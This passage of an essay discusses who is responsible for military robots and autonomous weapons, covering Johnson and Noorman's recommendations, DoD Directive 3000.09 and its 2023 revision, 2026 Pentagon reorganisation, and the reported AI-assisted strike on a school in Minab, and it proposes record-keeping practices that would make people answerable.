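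Before a unit receives a robot, the officers who plan its use would have to list every task and who will do it, including the tasks given to the machine. Officials who buy robots would have to specify the interface in the contract, since a commander in the field can't add a display that the manufacturer left out. Commanders would have to check that people do their listed tasks, and ask for an explanation when they don't, even if nobody was hurt.

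*Human Factors Ethics and Morality* (2014), a blog post on unmanned aircraft, draws a narrower lesson from the article. It summarizes the article's three conceptions of autonomy and concludes that collaborative autonomy is the most promising, because responsibility then rests with the human operator. That preference may be the blogger's own, and it fits the thesis poorly, because distributing tasks also gives duties to designers, testers and commanders. The post shows how easily readers can take "humans remain responsible" to mean that the person nearest the machine is responsible.

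### The advice to developers

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, from the winter of the same year, is explicit. It starts from the principle that responsibility for the behavior of artificial agents lies with human beings, and makes four recommendations:

1. Understand an artificial agent as a system of artifacts and social practices together.
2. Address responsibility in the early stages of development.
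3. Specify claims about an agent's autonomy carefully and explicitly.
4. Think about responsibility in terms of responsibility practices.

The fourth is the thesis of the *Military Review* article, and the third matches the article's distinction among three meanings of "autonomous". The article's example for the third is a drone that can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. Engineers call it autonomous, but these tasks are very far from choosing targets in combat, and someone may still have to monitor the aircraft when conditions are irregular. A procurement officer who reads "autonomous" in a brochure should therefore ask which tasks the word covers.

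The second recommendation has the most practical consequences. Designers' early decisions can rule out some ways of assigning responsibility later. Soon after Google began testing its driverless car on public streets, a debate began about liability law in California and Nevada, but engineers had already settled much of how the car should behave. Johnson and Noorman suggest that designers could build in a recorder to establish the chain of events after an accident. In a weapons program, officials could also decide before signing the contract who will examine the recording if a strike goes wrong.

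Johnson and Noorman address the paper to developers, policy makers, managers, financiers, journalists and the public, few of whom can give the others orders. An army can create a responsibility practice much faster. Johnson and Noorman note that military culture, written codes and the court decisions that refined those codes support a soldier's duty to follow orders. A colonel who wants every target compared with the flight schedule can order it immediately and punish anyone who fails to do it.

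The chain of command has limits, though. The programmer who decided how the software treats a silent transponder works for a company, so no colonel can order her to explain the decision. The military's best chance of getting that explanation is to require it in the contract, so the advice to start early matters more to an army than to most of the people the paper addresses. Rank can also discourage a junior tester from reporting a flaw in a weapon that a general wants.

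### Directive 3000.09

US policy already assigned some of these duties in advance. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, eighteen months before the article appeared, so the article cannot have influenced the original, and there is no evidence that it influenced the 2023 revision. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news story, attributes the revision to advances in technology and to changes in the department's structure and the security environment.

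An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as a weapon that can choose and attack targets on its own after someone activates it. This definition comes from the original Department of Defense directive, which The Strategy Bridge's *Warbot Ethics* quotes. The current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes "operator-supervised" weapons in the category, so a weapon can count as autonomous even if someone is watching it.

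The directive's best-known provision requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ..." It does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator. So an officer may exercise her judgment entirely by setting these limits.

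The policy does not specify which levels are appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for keeping the 2012 wording instead of clarifying its ambiguities. That wording could support either side of an argument about the friendly-fire case from the previous section. A defender of the badly arranged version could argue that the commander used her judgment when she cleared the aircraft to fire, while a critic could reply that three seconds left the operator no room for judgment.

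The directive's procedures are more definite. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack by firing at incoming missiles and other equipment. The directive permits even autonomous weapons that attack people, provided the senior officials approve them.

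The military services must test weapons under realistic conditions, test them again after changes, and monitor whether a change in the design or the surroundings requires more testing. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. These rules partly address the worry about software that learns. If the surveillance aircraft with the image recognizer carried missiles, somebody would have a duty to notice that snow was a new environment, but officials would still have to decide whether the difference was large enough to require more testing or a new review.

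The directive also makes a point about interfaces similar to the article's. Operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which are the system's, get clear feedback on its status, and know how to switch functions on and off. In the badly arranged case, such an interface would have helped the operator understand the "supervisor" role, but he would still have had only three seconds.

The directive handles forward-looking responsibility well by Johnson and Noorman's standards, because it assigns duties to particular offices. Its policy on what happens after a failure is much less developed. People who authorize, direct or operate the weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, and the department's ethical principles for AI add that personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use it. Neither provision specifies who must explain a wrongful attack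 or who is entitled to the explanation.

Other military rules cover part of what the article asks for. In *Warbot Ethics* Brian Michelson, a retired Army officer, quotes the regulation that makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do", including what they delegate. The services also conduct formal investigations, which can lead to criminal charges, the removal of a leader, changes to equipment or exoneration. Michelson asks readers to imagine an AI-enabled helicopter that mistakenly attacks civilians, and points out that the description nearly fits a 2015 attack in which a crewed American gunship struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Army would investigate both in the same way, so Michelson thinks robots require only an extension of existing tools.

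This works well for the commander but less well for the people who made earlier decisions. Neither the company that wrote the software nor the under secretary who approved the weapon is under her command. An investigator may conclude that the equipment or the institution failed, in which case no individual has to answer for it. The department could fix this by requiring the officials who approved a weapon to answer investigators' questions about it in writing.

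The 2023 revision, the first major update since 2012 (introduction to Scharre 2023), did little to change this balance. Breaking Defense reported that it expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review, a working group and the ethical principles, but set no major new limits on development.

The changes of 2026 mostly concern organization and purchasing. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,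 2026) described the deadlines that followed. Hegseth also moved to reform the slow approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Having fewer offices could make it easier to find the person who owed a duty, but with faster approvals, a tester might not be able to report problems in time. The department's basic term, "autonomous weapons," also remains in dispute. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what it means, and called for an update.

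### The strike on Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attributed the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began.

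Maven supports people who choose and approve targets, and is not itself an autonomous weapon. It reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

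Sparrow's argument therefore does not apply, since it concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09 does not seem to apply to Maven either, because it covers only weapon systems. The ethical principles it quotes cover the department's AI in general, but its senior reviews do not. A tool that helps people pick a thousand targets can thus go without the senior review that a single new autonomous missile would need. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) warns against drawing the line so sharply, because militaries increasingly use such tools alongside autonomous weapons in one connected system. It also observes that human targeting already has an accountability gap, and urges readers not to accept that gap as inevitable.

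Which practices would have made someone answerable? The answer depends on causes that the Pentagon has not confirmed, but each reported cause suggests one.

If the intelligence was outdated, somebody should have had the duty to keep it current. For example, every entry on a target list could carry an analyst's name and the date she last confirmed what the building was, and the software could block any entry not confirmed in the past 30 days. An investigator could then ask the analyst what she had checked, or ask a commander why he had switched off the 30-day rule.

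To keep warnings about targets from being ignored, the military should require whoever receives one to accept it, or reject it in writing with reasons, before anyone can fire. An officer who rejected a warning would then have to explain that decision, and an officer who never opened it would have neglected a personally assigned duty.

Over-reliance on AI is harder to detect. The total number of targets does not show how carefully anyone reviewed them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and analysts may have prepared many of the targets before the war. A useful record would include how long each reviewer spent and what evidence she consulted apart from the software's output. A commander who saw reviewers approving every suggestion in 20 seconds would have a duty to slow them down.

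An army could adopt all of these practices without settling any philosophical question about machines, which supports Johnson and Noorman's thesis. The Minab strike gives less support to Johnson's expectation that existing practices will keep people answerable. Humans reportedly made the final decisions, but despite worldwide attention, the public still had no official account in late November. Investigators may have privately questioned those involved, but if Sparrow is right about what the dead are owed, the children's families are entitled to an explanation too.

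### Judgment before launch

Filler, writing in May 2026, rejects both the fear of runaway superintelligent machines and the confidence that better data can turn war into an optimization problem. Filler thinks both distract from a more immediate danger. The introduction's title, "Morality Under Machine Pressure", and the opening remark from Rickover about delegation suggest a worry that commanders will surrender their judgment to machines. Such a surrender would be hard to detect afterward, because nobody can tell from a logged approval of a target at 2:14 a.m. whether the commander thought about it, unless she also had to record her reasons.

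The philosopher Nathan Wood defends weapons that operate without live human oversight. He holds that limits set before launch can be enough to keep responsibility clear. The directive is compatible with this view, since it lets commanders rely on limits of time and area.

Wood's position and the worry about surrendered judgment are compatible in an easy case. A commander sends a weapon to spend 30 minutes searching a stretch of desert road for rocket launchers, just after a reconnaissance flight found no civilians there. She has used her own judgment, and the limits she set make clear what she is responsible for, as Wood wants. Watching the weapon on a screen might add little. Minab suggests that human approval of a target doesn't guarantee much either if the information behind the approval is out of date.

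Suppose she lets the same weapon search for three days. On the second day refugees start using the road, and the weapon mistakes one of their trucks for a launcher. Wood can still say who is responsible, because she chose the three days. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have known about the refugees and whether she could have recalled the weapon. The worry about surrendered judgment applies even earlier, to whether she chose the three days herself or accepted the planning software's suggestion.
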